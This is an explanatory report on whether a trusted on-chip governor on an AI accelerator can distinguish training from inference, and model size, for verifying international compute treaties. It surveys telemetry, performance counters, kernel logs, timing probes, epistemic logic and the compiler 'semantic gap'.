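# Whether a Single AI Accelerator Can Tell What Workload It Is Running

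## Accelerators, AI workloads and the idea of an on-chip governor

An AI accelerator is a computer chip built for the large matrix calculations that make up most of the work of artificial intelligence. The best-known kinds are NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Developers use accelerators mainly for training, which creates or changes a model by adjusting the numbers inside it, and inference, which runs a finished model to answer requests. Several proposals for international agreements on AI would restrict large training runs but not inference on existing models. Enforcing such an agreement requires finding out which job a chip is doing. One idea is to give part of this task to an on-chip governor, a small trusted monitor on or beside each accelerator that checks whether the chip's use follows the agreed rule.

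Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty of this kind in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point arithmetic operations, such as multiplications). Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴. The draft also caps further training of an existing model at 10²³ FLOP and requires advance approval for any run above 10²². Companies could keep running their old models on the same chips, so the first task of chip monitoring in the draft is to tell inference from training. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) explain that a verifier might settle for such a crude distinction because nobody yet understands the dangers of AI well enough to write a rule that bans only dangerous projects. The absence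 of large training runs serves as a stand-in for the absence of dangerous projects.

Knowing the type of chip is not enough to tell what workload it is running. NVIDIA markets its current Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs, for every stage of training and for inference. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) compared checking AI training to nuclear inspection, because the same types of centrifuge can produce uranium for power stations and for bombs.

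The proposals differ in how much they rely on the chip itself. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for agreements and finds on-chip verification in four. All four also include measurements from outside the chip and on-site inspectors, so none relies on the governor alone.

### The parts of an accelerator

Many small compute units do the arithmetic in parallel. NVIDIA calls them streaming multiprocessors, and the A100, a GPU from 2020, has 108. Each contains four tensor cores, which are circuits built to multiply small blocks of matrices. For the number formats they support, tensor cores are 16 times as fast as the general-purpose circuits beside them, according to the textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

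Stacks of high-bandwidth memory close to the compute units hold the model and the data in use. A Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of this memory. NVIDIA gives the transfer rate as 19.2 terabytes per second, enough to read the entire memory in about 15 milliseconds. The rate matters because compute units sit idle until the data they need arrives.

An accelerator depends on an ordinary computer, the host, to start its work. NVIDIA's *Programming Model*, a chapter of the company's guide for programmers, describes how an application starts on the host's central processor, copies data into the accelerator's memory and then launches kernels. A kernel is a small program that runs on the accelerator, such as a matrix multiplication. Each launch starts many threads, often millions, which execute the same code on different pieces of the data. The host can do other work in the meantime or wait for the result.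 Over a day the chip receives a very long series of launches and blocks of data, which need not include a label identifying the overall job.

Fast links connect the accelerator to other chips. A Rubin GPU has 3 terabytes per second of bandwidth on NVLink, which connects it to the other GPUs in its rack, and 0.45 terabytes per second to the data center's wider network. Developers need these links because the largest models do not fit into one chip's memory and would take far too long to train on one chip.

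Accelerators from other makers share this general layout. *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of an online guide to scaling models, describes Google's chip as a core for matrix multiplication attached to a stack of high-bandwidth memory.

### Training and inference

Most current AI models are neural networks, which are chains of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by matrices of stored numbers, called weights, and passes the result to the next layer. The weights determine how the model responds to any input. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its basic operation is to assign a probability to every token that could come next.

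Training repeats one step a very large number of times. According to *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide from the AI company Hugging Face, that step typically has three phases on a single GPU. The first is the forward pass, in which the model computes its output from a batch of training examples. The training program then measures the error. Suppose the training text reads "the capital of France is Paris", and the model, given everything before the last word, assigns "Paris" a probability of 0.2. The usual measure of error is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, here 1.61. If the model had assigned a probability of 0.5, the error would have been 0.69.

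Next comes the backward pass. The program works through the layers in reverse order and computes, for each weight, how the error would change if that weight rose slightly. The result is called the gradient. Finally, the optimizer update changes the stored weights so as to reduce the error. In its simplest form the rule is

new weight = old weight − η × gradient,

where η, the learning rate, is a small number that sets the size of the adjustment. The next step starts from the changed weights and a fresh batch of examples.

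For the largest models, developers spread this work over thousands of chips for weeks. Meta trained its biggest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion weights, on 16,000 NVIDIA H100 GPUs (Petrie and Aarne, 2025, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*). The Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 GPUs for 56 days to train DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. In such runs, each chip holds part of the model, part of the data, or both, and exchanges results with the others throughout.

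Inference uses only the forward pass, so it computes no gradients and leaves the weights unchanged. For a language model, it has two stages. In prompt processing, the model processes all the tokens of the user's request together and stores intermediate results in the key-value (KV) cache. In token generation, it produces the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on those before it. An answer of 500 tokens therefore takes roughly 500 forward passes, each of which uses the KV cache to avoid processing the whole text again. Response speed also becomes a concern in its own right, as Google Cloud's *Scale a model on TPUs* notes.

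Training itself comes in several kinds:

- Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage, in which a model starts from random weights and learns general patterns from a very large dataset.
- Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model, usually on a smaller and more specialized dataset.
- In reinforcement learning the model produces outputs of its own, a scoring procedure grades them, and the training makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

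Developers often use "post-training" to mean everything that follows pretraining. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues counts any process that optimizes a model's weights as a training run, and it classes all new training of a model that predates the treaty as post-training.

### The on-chip governor

In an early proposal by Shavit, the chip's firmware, the low-level software built into a device, would occasionally save a copy of the weights in the chip's memory. The developer would keep a record of each training run, including the data and settings, so that inspectors could later check whether the recorded run would have produced the saved weights. Inspectors would therefore rely mostly on the developer's records, rather than the chip, to learn what the chip had been running.

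Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, is a more ambitious design. Its developers published an interim report in August 2024 and a fuller account in April 2025. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) argue that rival states will hesitate to restrain their own AI industries without good evidence that the others are doing the same. Inspections thorough enough to provide that evidence could expose commercial and military secrets. A neutral third party could inspect everything and report only whether each side had kept the rules, but no institution exists that all the major powers would trust with such access. FlexHEG is meant to let a device fill that role.

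The device has two main parts, a guarantee processor and a tamper-resistant enclosure. The guarantee processor is a small auxiliary processor between the accelerator and the outside world. It has access to the data and instructions that pass between them, and it checks the accelerator's use against a rule. The enclosure surrounds both the guarantee processor and the accelerator. If someone tries to break in, the device erases its secret keys and can no longer sign statements that others would accept as genuine. In normal operation it could certify, for example, that a model took less than a certain amount of computation to train, without disclosing the exact figure or anything else about the model. The owners or a group of states could also configure it to block forbidden work. Petrie and colleagues want the whole design open to public inspection so that no party has to trust the device without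 being able to check it.

No such system is in use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI and lists on-chip operation counting, including flexHEG's version, among those that still need research and development. It cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, with another four years before enough chips would have the mechanism. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype, but it measures the chip's power consumption and is far from the full design. Evidence about what a governor could detect therefore has to come mostly from ordinary accelerators and from theory.

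A governor can separate permitted from forbidden uses only where the computations differ, so its rules have to concern the computation rather than the user's intention. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model that searches a computer system for security flaws. The chip can do the same work whether the user means to repair the flaws or exploit them.

### From rules to questions

The European Union's AI Act already places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, although, as Ansari observes, regulators depend on the developers' own figures. A treaty could adopt a similar compute threshold, ban new training altogether, or restrict the design of models, for instance by capping the number of weights. For chips in small-scale use, Petrie and colleagues suggest a simpler rule that limits how many may work together.

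To apply such rules, a governor would need answers to four questions about its chip:

1. Is the chip training a model or running one? A ban on training that leaves inference free depends entirely on the answer.
2. If it is training, is this pretraining or fine-tuning? Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP could win approval as the pretraining of a new model, but would break the treaty as further training of an old one.
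3. How large is the model? A cap on size needs this figure directly. It also bears on compute thresholds, because a model that uses more weights for each token needs more arithmetic to process it.
4. Is the chip working alone or as part of a larger run?

The fourth question is needed because, in practice, no single chip of this kind exceeds a compute threshold by itself. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, at an optimistic but realistic level of efficiency, would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. One H100 would need about 32 years, and more than three centuries to reach the European threshold, while an AI chip typically lasts a few years. At the same efficiency, 16,000 H100s, the number Meta used for Llama 3, would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in less than a day. Even a perfect count of one chip's operations therefore cannot show whether a run is over the limit unless the governor also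 has information about the other chips working on the same model.

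## What a chip can observe, and what it means to know something locally

A governor can use only what it can log about its own chip. This record has five layers: physical signals such as power draw, routine telemetry, performance counters, the kernels that the host launches, and the contents of memory and link traffic. Petrie and Aarne list nearly the same sources for flexHEG. The layers are ordered roughly from least to most revealing, and the risk to the owner's secrets rises in the same order.

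### Physical signals

A working chip draws power, gives off heat and creates an electromagnetic field. Petrie and Aarne point out that an operator would find it hard to falsify power draw without altering the hardware, which makes it useful to a verifier. Most recent NVIDIA GPUs have a built-in power sensor that measures the voltage across a tiny resistor in the supply line, and reading the sensor does not slow the workload.

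The sensor measures power less accurately than it appears to. *Part-time Power Measurements* (Yang, Adámek and Armour, 2023) tested it on more than 70 GPUs. On the A100 and H100, it samples only a quarter of the running time, so the power can change sharply in the other three quarters without affecting the reading. For one short program on an A100, the reported power ranged from 80 to 200 watts. The sensor also has an error of about 5%. For comparison, the researchers' external meter on the supply cables took 5,000 readings a second.

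Coarse power readings reveal little beyond how hard the chip is working, but finer measurements can reveal much more. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021), Maia and Xiao used a $3 magnetic sensor on a GPU's power cable to recover a neural network's layer structure and design settings. In *Kraken* (2026), Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues sampled electromagnetic emissions 20 billion times a second and extracted weights from a small network running on an NVIDIA chip for compact devices. They also detected emissions through glass from a desktop GPU running a language model 100 centimeters away. Physical signals are therefore the least revealing layer only if they are sampled slowly. An agreement meant to protect secrets would have to limit the sampling rate as well as the type of sensor.

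### Telemetry

Telemetry is the set of coarse readings a chip reports about itself. On NVIDIA GPUs, programs get these readings through an interface called NVML. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) collected nine of them once a second and found no measurable slowdown. The nine were compute utilization, memory utilization, memory used, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing in each direction between chip and host. A day of monitoring produces about 780,000 numbers per chip, none of which contains code, weights or training data.

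The names of these signals can mislead. NVIDIA's documentation for *nvmlUtilization_t* defines compute utilization as the share of the sample period (between a sixth of a second and one second) during which at least one kernel was running. A kernel that occupies one of an A100's 108 multiprocessors can therefore produce the same 100% reading as a kernel that fills them all.

### Performance counters

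Performance counters are circuits that count events such as instructions issued or bytes loaded. A governor could use them in two ways, one of which requires far more resources than the other.

Reading totals for the whole chip has little effect on performance. NVIDIA's monitoring software does this once a second by default and at most ten times a second. Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring*, report the same minimum of 100 milliseconds between samples for a similar interface, which they used for four weeks on a production system.

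Two of these readings are enough to estimate how much arithmetic a chip is doing. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, compute

utilization = tensor-core activity × (clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed),

where tensor-core activity is the share of clock cycles in which the matrix circuits are executing instructions. Suppose an H100's tensor cores are active in half of all cycles and the clock runs at 90% of its maximum. Utilization is then 45%. The chip's peak rate is 989 trillion operations a second in a 16-bit number format, so it is performing about 445 trillion a second, or 3.8 × 10¹⁹ a day. In an 8-bit format the same reading would mean about twice as many operations, because the activity counter does not distinguish between formats. A governor that wanted to count FLOP would need to find out the format some other way.

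Pedersen and colleagues compared their measure with the efficiency that 608 training jobs reported, and found a correlation of 0.78. Some of the disagreement came from errors in the jobs' reports. One job on 288 GPUs reported 54% of peak performance while the counters showed 26%, because the training software had miscounted the arithmetic in an unusual model design. The counters avoided this error because they need no information about the model. For the same reason, their readings do not identify the model or its purpose.

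Profiling each kernel separately gives a much finer picture of how it uses the chip, but it adds a lot of overhead. McDougall, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Penrose*, put the slowdown from full profiling at 2 to 10 times. Rahman and Tajdari cite an overhead of 1,200–5,300% for an earlier monitoring proposal that relied on a debugging tool.

McDougall and colleagues cut the average slowdown to 0.045%, in simulation, by profiling only an occasional kernel and combining the results from many users. If a monitor profiles one kernel in every 100, starting from a random point, the chance that it has caught a particular kernel after u runs is

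1 − 0.99ᵘ.

This comes to 1% after one run, 63% after 100 and more than 99.99% after 1,000. A lone governor can't draw on other users, but a workload that repeats the same kernels thousands of times, as training does, would give it a similar number of chances. The governor could still miss something that happened only once.

### Kernel launches

A governor placed between the host and the accelerator could log every kernel launch, including the kernel's code and its arguments, such as the sizes and memory addresses of the matrices to multiply. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate ten kernels a second at one kilobyte each, or less than a gigabyte per chip per day. A workload made of many short kernels would produce far more data.

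The launches carry no reliable label for the job that produced them, but McDougall and colleagues found that their sequence can serve as a fingerprint. They identify each kernel by a hash, a short code computed from its contents, and compare sequences by the runs of eight kernels they share. If the similarity exceeds 0.85, they treat two sequences as the same application. Because they consider the sequences sensitive, their design hides them from both the chip designer and the server that collects the data. The launch arguments can be even more sensitive, because they can include matrix dimensions, which depend on the model's design.

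A match shows that a program resembles one already on file. It is evidence about training only if someone has previously established what the filed program does.

### Memory and link traffic

The deepest layer contains the data itself: weights, intermediate results, training examples and users' requests. Giving a monitor full access to this data would expose most of the owner's secrets. FlexHEG would therefore analyze the data inside the device and release only a signed conclusion.

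The volume of data is a second difficulty. According to Petrie and Aarne, an H100 can move roughly 3 terabytes a second to its own memory, 900 gigabytes a second over NVLink, and 128 gigabytes a second over the connection that leads to the host and the wider network. A small auxiliary processor could not store all of this data. It could instead take occasional copies of the memory, as in Shavit's proposal, and keep only a hash of each. Even that is awkward on a running chip, because moving 80 gigabytes over the slowest of the three connections takes more than 0.6 seconds, long enough for the chip to overwrite its entire memory about 20 times. The governor would have to pause the chip or accept a copy that mixes data from different moments.

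For link traffic, Petrie and Aarne propose an interlock, a component on the only path by which data and instructions can enter the accelerator. This lets the governor log everything that arrives without trusting the accelerator's internal workings. The interlock could also encrypt outgoing data so that only approved chips could read it. They estimate that encrypting all NVLink traffic would take computing power equal to about 3% of an H100's, and encrypting all memory traffic about 11%. They consider traffic between chips very important because each accelerator "in isolation may appear to be doing standard matrix multiplications".

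### What it means for a chip to know something

That remark raises a question of principle. Suppose a governor had all five layers, complete and accurate. Which facts could it establish? Computer scientists worked out a precise way to answer this for networks of ordinary computers. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, start from a processor's local history, which consists of its initial state and the messages it has sent and received, with the times if it has a clock. Two situations are indistinguishable to the processor if they give it the same view, meaning the part of its history on which its knowledge rests. The processor knows a fact only if the fact holds in every situation that it cannot distinguish from the actual one. Applied to an accelerator, with the local record as the view, the definition reads:

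chip *i* knows *F* in situation *s* if and only if *F* is true in every possible situation *s′* where record*ᵢ*(*s′*) = record*ᵢ*(*s*).

"Know" is a technical term here and implies no awareness.

To illustrate the definition, suppose a model has two layers with one weight each, the first on chip 1 and the second on chip 2. In situation A, the chips are answering a user's request. In situation B, a developer is fine-tuning only the second layer. Chip 1 receives the same input, 2, at the same time in both situations.

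| | Situation A: inference | Situation B: fine-tuning layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input to chip 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Weight on chip 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Chip 1 sends to chip 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Weight on chip 2, before | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Output of chip 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Correct answer supplied to chip 2 | none | 4 |
| Weight on chip 2, after | 0.5 | 0.56 |

In situation B, chip 2 compares its output of 3 with the correct answer of 4. If the error is half the squared difference, the gradient is (3 − 4) × 6 = −6, and a learning rate of 0.01 raises the weight from 0.5 to 0.56. Chip 1's weight stays fixed, so it needs no gradient and receives nothing back from chip 2.

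Chip 1 knows that it multiplied 2 by 3, because that is true in both situations. It does not know in either situation whether a model is being trained, because its record is the same in both. A more detailed log would not help, since the table already includes everything in chip 1's memory and on its link. Chip 2 can tell the situations apart, because its record in situation B, where training is under way, contains the correct answer and the changed weight. If chip 2 sent chip 1 a trustworthy message saying whether training was under way, chip 1's record would differ between the situations and it would know as well.

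Halpern and Moses show that, under this definition, a processor whose view is its complete history knows at least as much as it would with any other view. No summary of the local record can therefore settle a question that the full record cannot. A governor that keeps only its current state can lose knowledge, because two different pasts may have led to the same state. The definition also ignores the effort of calculation, so a small processor may count as knowing a fact that follows from its record but that it could never work out in practice.

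Local knowledge also depends on which situations are considered possible. If inspectors had established that chip 2 could not change its weights, situation B would be ruled out, and chip 1's unchanged record would be enough to show that the pair was doing inference. Outside information can therefore support new conclusions from a chip's record without any new measurements. Combining the records of many chips also helps, by distinguishing situations that look the same in each record alone.

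### Three grades of answer

Under this definition, a chip does not know a fact if there is even one possible exception, however rare. A regulator may accept less than knowledge, so it helps to sort the facts about a chip into three grades.

- **Observed directly.** The record contains the fact or settles it with certainty. Examples are that a certain kernel was launched, or that a block of memory changed between two copies.
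- **Inferred with an error rate.** The record tends to look different when the fact is true than when it is false, but the two cases overlap. A classifier can then do better than guessing, though it will sometimes be wrong. Software that labels a workload as training on the basis of its power draw gives answers of this grade.
- **Not knowable locally.** The complete record can be the same whether the fact is true or false, and nothing in it favors one answer over the other. Whether chip 1 in the example is contributing to training belongs here.

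Halpern and Moses draw a related distinction between knowledge, which must be true, and belief, which may be false. A classifier's output is a belief in this sense. Its error rate also depends on the mix of workloads used to measure it. If 990 of 1,000 pairs of chips with the record in the example were doing inference, a governor that always answered "inference" would be wrong 1% of the time. That error rate would not apply to an operator who had deliberately chosen situation B.

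The same fact can have different grades at different layers. From power readings, a governor could at best infer that a chip's weights were changing. With two accurate copies of the memory and knowledge of where the weights are stored, it could observe the change directly. The third grade applies only to questions that remain open even with all five layers.

### Whether the record can be trusted

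So far we have assumed that the record is accurate, but many readings reach a monitor through software that the operator controls. NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale*, for example, describes a fleet-monitoring service that collects telemetry through an agent, a small program running on the monitored machine. This suits owners tracking their own equipment, but for an outside regulator, the problem is that someone with full control of the machine could alter what the program reports.

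If readings could be false, more situations are possible under the definition. For example, if the operator could have forged a recorded reading of 400 watts, the chip may have drawn 700 watts while the software reported 400. The governor then knows only that it received the number 400. Even facts of the first grade depend on a trustworthy route from the sensor to the record.

Rahman and Tajdari name three protections that their own method would need against an operator who owns the hardware:

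- **A protected read path.** The monitor has to obtain the readings from a source that the operator cannot tamper with, such as verified firmware. Otherwise the operator's software could simply return invented values.
- **A signed channel.** The hardware signs the readings with a key of its own, so that nobody can replace them on the way to the verifier. Each message also has to be tied to a fresh random number, which prevents an operator from sending old readings from a permitted workload again.
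- **Secure boot.** The chip starts the monitoring software only after checking that it is the approved version. This covers the classifier as well, since an altered one could label every workload as inference.

The requirements are lighter when a cloud company monitors its customers, who control their own programs but not the machine underneath.

None of these protections is absolute. Petrie and Aarne note that physical attacks can defeat secure boot on some devices, which is one reason for flexHEG's tamper-resistant enclosure. They also suggest comparing several independent measurements, so that someone cheating would have to falsify all of them consistently. The guarantee processor could also repeat a random part of the accelerator's calculations and compare the results. It would need roughly 1/192 of a Blackwell GPU's computing power to keep up with one of that chip's 192 multiprocessors.

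### Timing the chip instead of trusting its counters

In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) explore what a verifier could learn if neither the host nor the GPU were trustworthy. They point out that a host with sufficient privileges can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters, and that researchers have repeatedly broken the protected areas of processors that are meant to keep software safe from the host. They instead propose sending the GPU a calculation that nobody could have done in advance, checking the answer and timing the response. The answer comes back late if other work is competing for the same circuits.

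They built four such probes, each aimed at a different part of the chip:

- The proof-of-work probe asks for an input whose hash falls below a set value. The GPU can find one only by trial and error, which occupies many of its parallel threads and some of its memory.
- The delay-function probe sets a long chain of calculations in which each step needs the result of the one before. The work cannot be shortened by running the steps in parallel, and it loads the general-purpose circuits.
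- The matrix probe requires multiplications of large matrices, in this case 32,768 by 32,768, which load the tensor cores. The verifier can check the result without repeating the whole calculation.
- The memory probe stores a large block of random data on the GPU. At unpredictable moments it demands a calculation that has to read this data in scattered order, which is slow if the owner has moved the block elsewhere to make room.

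Monfared and colleagues ran the first two on a T4, an older and smaller NVIDIA GPU, and the last two on an H100. Each probe ran at the same time as language models of various sizes on the same chip. On the T4, a model using about 2 gigabytes of memory delayed the proof-of-work answers moderately, and one using about 9 gigabytes delayed them more. The matrix probe slowed down most when it ran alongside the models that used the tensor cores most heavily.

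The memory probe gave the clearest result. With a 60-gigabyte block, responses took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the host's memory than when it was on the GPU. A model with 72 billion weights needed so much space that part of the block spilled into the host's memory, and the delay revealed this. The probe hardly affected power use or the speed of the language models, but it reserves most of the chip's memory for data with no other use. The other three probes, which ran continuously in the tests, raised power consumption and noticeably slowed the models.

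These results are evidence that a chip is busy and, to some extent, of which parts are busy, but they do not identify the workload. A late response to the matrix probe means that something else was using the tensor cores, which could be training, inference or a scientific simulation. Monfared and colleagues tested the probes only alongside inference, so their data contain no comparison with training. They also set no thresholds for raising an alarm and did not measure rates of false alarms or missed cases, so the error rate for detecting a busy chip is still unknown.

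A quick answer may be more useful to a verifier than a late one, because it suggests that the chip wasn't running another heavy workload at the time. But the verifier also needs to be confident that the right chip answered. Monfared and colleagues describe a way to recognize a GPU model by tiny rounding differences in its arithmetic, but two GPUs of the same model produce the same pattern, so an operator with a spare H100 could have it answer for another H100.

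## The gap between chip operations and their meaning for a model

A treaty rule concerns models, weights and training, but a governor's record contains kernel launches, memory addresses and blocks of numbers. Computer scientists call this difference between levels of description the semantic gap. Even if the record is trustworthy, somebody still has to work out what the recorded operations mean for a model.

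### Where the term comes from

Computer designers used the term "semantic gap" in the 1970s and 1980s for the distance between programming languages and the instructions that a processor executes. In the early 2000s, researchers working on virtual machines applied it to monitoring. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system. A program called a hypervisor runs beneath it and controls the real hardware. Security researchers saw this lower layer as a good place for a monitor, because an intruder who takes over an operating system can switch off a virus scanner running inside it but can't easily reach the hypervisor. But a hypervisor handles memory pages and processor registers, while security rules concern files, users and running programs.

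*A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection* (Garfinkel and Rosenblum, 2003) describes Livewire, a prototype that used knowledge of the operating system's internal structures to interpret raw memory. For example, Linux keeps a descriptor for each running program and links the descriptors in a chain with a known starting point. A monitor that knows how the descriptors are laid out can list the running programs by following the chain and reading the name in each one.

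This works as long as the operating system keeps to its own conventions. *SoK*, a 2014 survey by Jain, Baig and colleagues, therefore divides the problem in two. The weak semantic gap is the engineering task of building such tools for software that follows known conventions, which the survey describes as largely solved. The strong semantic gap is the same task when the software may be hostile. For example, a compromised operating system can keep a program running while leaving it out of the chain. *SoK* reports no known solution to the strong version. All the existing tools it covers assumed a benign operating system, even though people usually monitor an operating system because it may not be benign.

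A governor is in much the same position as a hypervisor. The software above it consists of libraries of standard kernels and a framework such as PyTorch, which developers use to build and train models. The governor faces the weak gap when the developer cooperates, and the strong gap when a government wants to train a model in secret.

Even the weak gap causes trouble in practice. According to *Seeing is believing* (2025), cloud operators have full access to the hardware but cannot see what their customers' workloads are doing. Some tools can infer how long each training step takes or how a job divides its work among chips, but they require changes to the software libraries the customer uses.

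### One layer from code to chip

Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer. Each transformer layer has a feed-forward part, which multiplies the list of numbers representing a token by one weight matrix to lengthen it, then multiplies the result by a second matrix to shorten it again. If the first matrix turns 4,096 numbers per token into 16,384, it holds 4,096 × 16,384 weights, or about 67 million.

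In the model code, a programmer gives this matrix a name and registers it as part of the model. The framework keeps a list of these weights, separate from the data passing through the model. At this level, a reader can see which layer is running and which numbers training would change.

PyTorch can then compile the code for a particular chip. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026) describes the main steps. A component called TorchDynamo extracts the operations from the Python program and arranges them in a graph that shows how each operation's result feeds into others. For training, the compiler adds the operations of the backward pass. The weights typically become inputs to the graph, like the data. Layer names may remain as notes for programmers, but the calculation no longer depends on them.

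The next component, TorchInductor, rewrites the graph as loops over individual numbers. *Optimus* (2026) explains that TorchInductor also groups operations for fusion, which combines them in one kernel. Fusion saves time because intermediate results do not have to travel to memory and back. *PyGraph* (2025) adds that TorchInductor can either generate a new kernel or call a ready-made one from a library such as NVIDIA's cuBLAS.

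Fusion combines several operations into one kernel, which makes them harder to tell apart. In a recommendation model running on Meta's accelerators, the compiler's fused kernels contained 3.9 operations on average and 12 at most, according to *Triton for MTIA* (2026). A launch log would show the 12-operation kernel as one entry. *Xtrace* (2026) notes that the fastest kernels tend to do more work per launch, which makes them harder to analyze with performance counters.

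Finally, the compiler turns each kernel into machine instructions. A kernel for matrix multiplication needs little more than the addresses and sizes of its matrices and a few settings. NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User Guide* defines the general operation as

C ← αAB + βC,

where A, B and C are matrices and α and β are ordinary numbers. In the forward pass, the weight matrix is argument A and the layer's input is argument B. Nothing in the formula marks A as a set of weights.

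| Form of the program | What it contains | What the translation has removed |
|---|---|---|
| Model code | Named layers and a list of weights | |
| Graph | Operations and the flow of data between them | The need for layer names; the separate status of weights |
| Kernels | Loops over arrays, with addresses and sizes | Boundaries between fused operations |
| Instructions | Loads, multiplications, additions and stores | The operations as named units |

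The table doesn't include the reason for running the job. A comment in the model code might describe the project as a successor to a company's chatbot, but removing the comment wouldn't change what the program computes.

A monitor can recover some of what the compiler removes. *NeuroDeX* (2025) presents a tool that identifies the type and settings of each operation in a compiled neural network, including fused operations, and reconstructs a working model. Some software also labels operations. In an older release of NVIDIA's Transformer Engine library, the matrix multiplication call has a setting called "grad" that indicates whether the operation is part of a gradient computation. This label would answer a governor's question directly if the software set it accurately, but changing it does not affect the result of a plain multiplication.

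### Three products with the same cost

Suppose a batch of 8,192 tokens reaches the layer. Let X be the input, with 8,192 rows and 4,096 columns, and W the weight matrix. The forward pass computes the output

Y = XW.

In the backward pass, the program receives a matrix G of the same size as Y, which gives the rate at which the error changes with each number in Y. It uses G to compute two more products:

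- input gradient = GWᵀ, which the program needs to continue the backward pass through earlier layers
- weight gradient = XᵀG, which the optimizer needs to update W

The raised T means that rows and columns have changed places. *Activation-Keyed Momentum* (2026) gives the standard rule for the cost of such products: multiplying an *a* × *b* matrix by a *b* × *c* matrix takes 2*abc* FLOP. For the forward product, this is

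2 × 8,192 × 4,096 × 16,384 ≈ 1.1 × 10¹² FLOP.

The two gradients involve the same three dimensions in a different order, so they cost the same.

| | Forward product, XW | Input gradient, GWᵀ | Weight gradient, XᵀG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension summed over | 4,096 inputs | 16,384 outputs | 8,192 tokens |
| Size of result | 8,192 × 16,384 | 8,192 × 4,096 | 4,096 × 16,384 |
| Where the result goes | Next operation in the model | Earlier layers | Optimizer |
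| Cost | 1.1 trillion FLOP | 1.1 trillion FLOP | 1.1 trillion FLOP |

*TESSERA v2* (2026) gives the same equality as 2 FLOP per weight per token for each product, or 6 for all three. At its peak 16-bit rate, an H100 would need about 1.1 milliseconds for each product. Monfared and colleagues cite analyses in which matrix multiplication accounts for more than 90% of a language model's floating-point operations. A governor that only counted operations would therefore have little basis for distinguishing a single forward product from a single gradient.

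The matrix sizes in the launch log don't always show whether a multiplication belongs to the forward or backward pass. The second matrix in the feed-forward part narrows 16,384 numbers per token back to 4,096. Its forward product multiplies an 8,192 × 16,384 matrix by a 16,384 × 4,096 matrix. The input gradient of the first matrix has the same sizes, so a launch with these sizes could belong to either. The first matrix's weight gradient is also ambiguous, because its sizes would fit 4,096 tokens passing forward through a layer with 8,192 inputs and 16,384 outputs.

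A longer log gives better clues. The weight gradient is always the same size as the weight matrix, however many tokens are in the batch. This is especially useful for models that send different tokens to different groups of weights, called experts, because the number of tokens reaching each expert keeps changing. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), which concerns the software for training the open Olmo models, explains that the number of tokens determines how many rows the result has in the forward product and the input gradient, but only how many terms go into each sum in the weight gradient. A governor could look for results that stay the same size while the number of terms in each sum changes.

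Number formats and memory layouts are further clues. The Olmo software uses an 8-bit format for the forward product and the input gradient, but currently uses a 16-bit format for the weight gradient. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) describes training in a 4-bit format, where the program needs a row-oriented version of G for the input gradient and a column-oriented version for the weight gradient. But these are choices in particular software, and a later release could change them.

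Where the result goes is closer to what a rule is about. In standard training, the program writes the weight gradient to memory, and the optimizer later reads it and updates the weights. A governor that could follow data between kernels might look for this sequence. But *FORGE* (2026) saves memory by fusing the optimizer update into the kernel that computes the weight gradient, so the new weights reach the chip's main memory but the gradient never does. A test for a stored gradient would miss this fused version, so it would be better to test for changed weights, which would work on both.

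### Recognizing patterns

One way to bridge the semantic gap is to learn which patterns in the record usually accompany training. Researchers collect labeled examples of training and inference, find features that differ between them, and use those features to build a fixed test or train a classifier. This doesn't require the developer's cooperation, but the link between the patterns and training is established only for workloads like those in the examples.

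NVIDIA tried a simple version of this on graphics cards in 2021. Ethereum, a cryptocurrency, rewarded miners for finding numbers whose hashes met a target. GPUs were good at this search, so miners were buying cards that NVIDIA had designed for video games. NVIDIA's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* announced that the new RTX 3060's driver software would detect "specific attributes" of Ethereum's mining algorithm and cut mining speed by about half. The company later added this limiter, known as Lite Hash Rate, to other cards.

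The conditions were unusually favorable because NVIDIA controlled both the chip and its driver, and the target was one public algorithm. Miners couldn't use a different calculation, because the Ethereum network would have rejected the answers. Even so, the limiter could recognize only that calculation and close relatives, not mining in general. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) reports that the limiter also slowed Ethereum Classic, which has a nearly identical algorithm, while some other currencies ran at full speed. Miners eventually defeated the limiter, mostly if not entirely.

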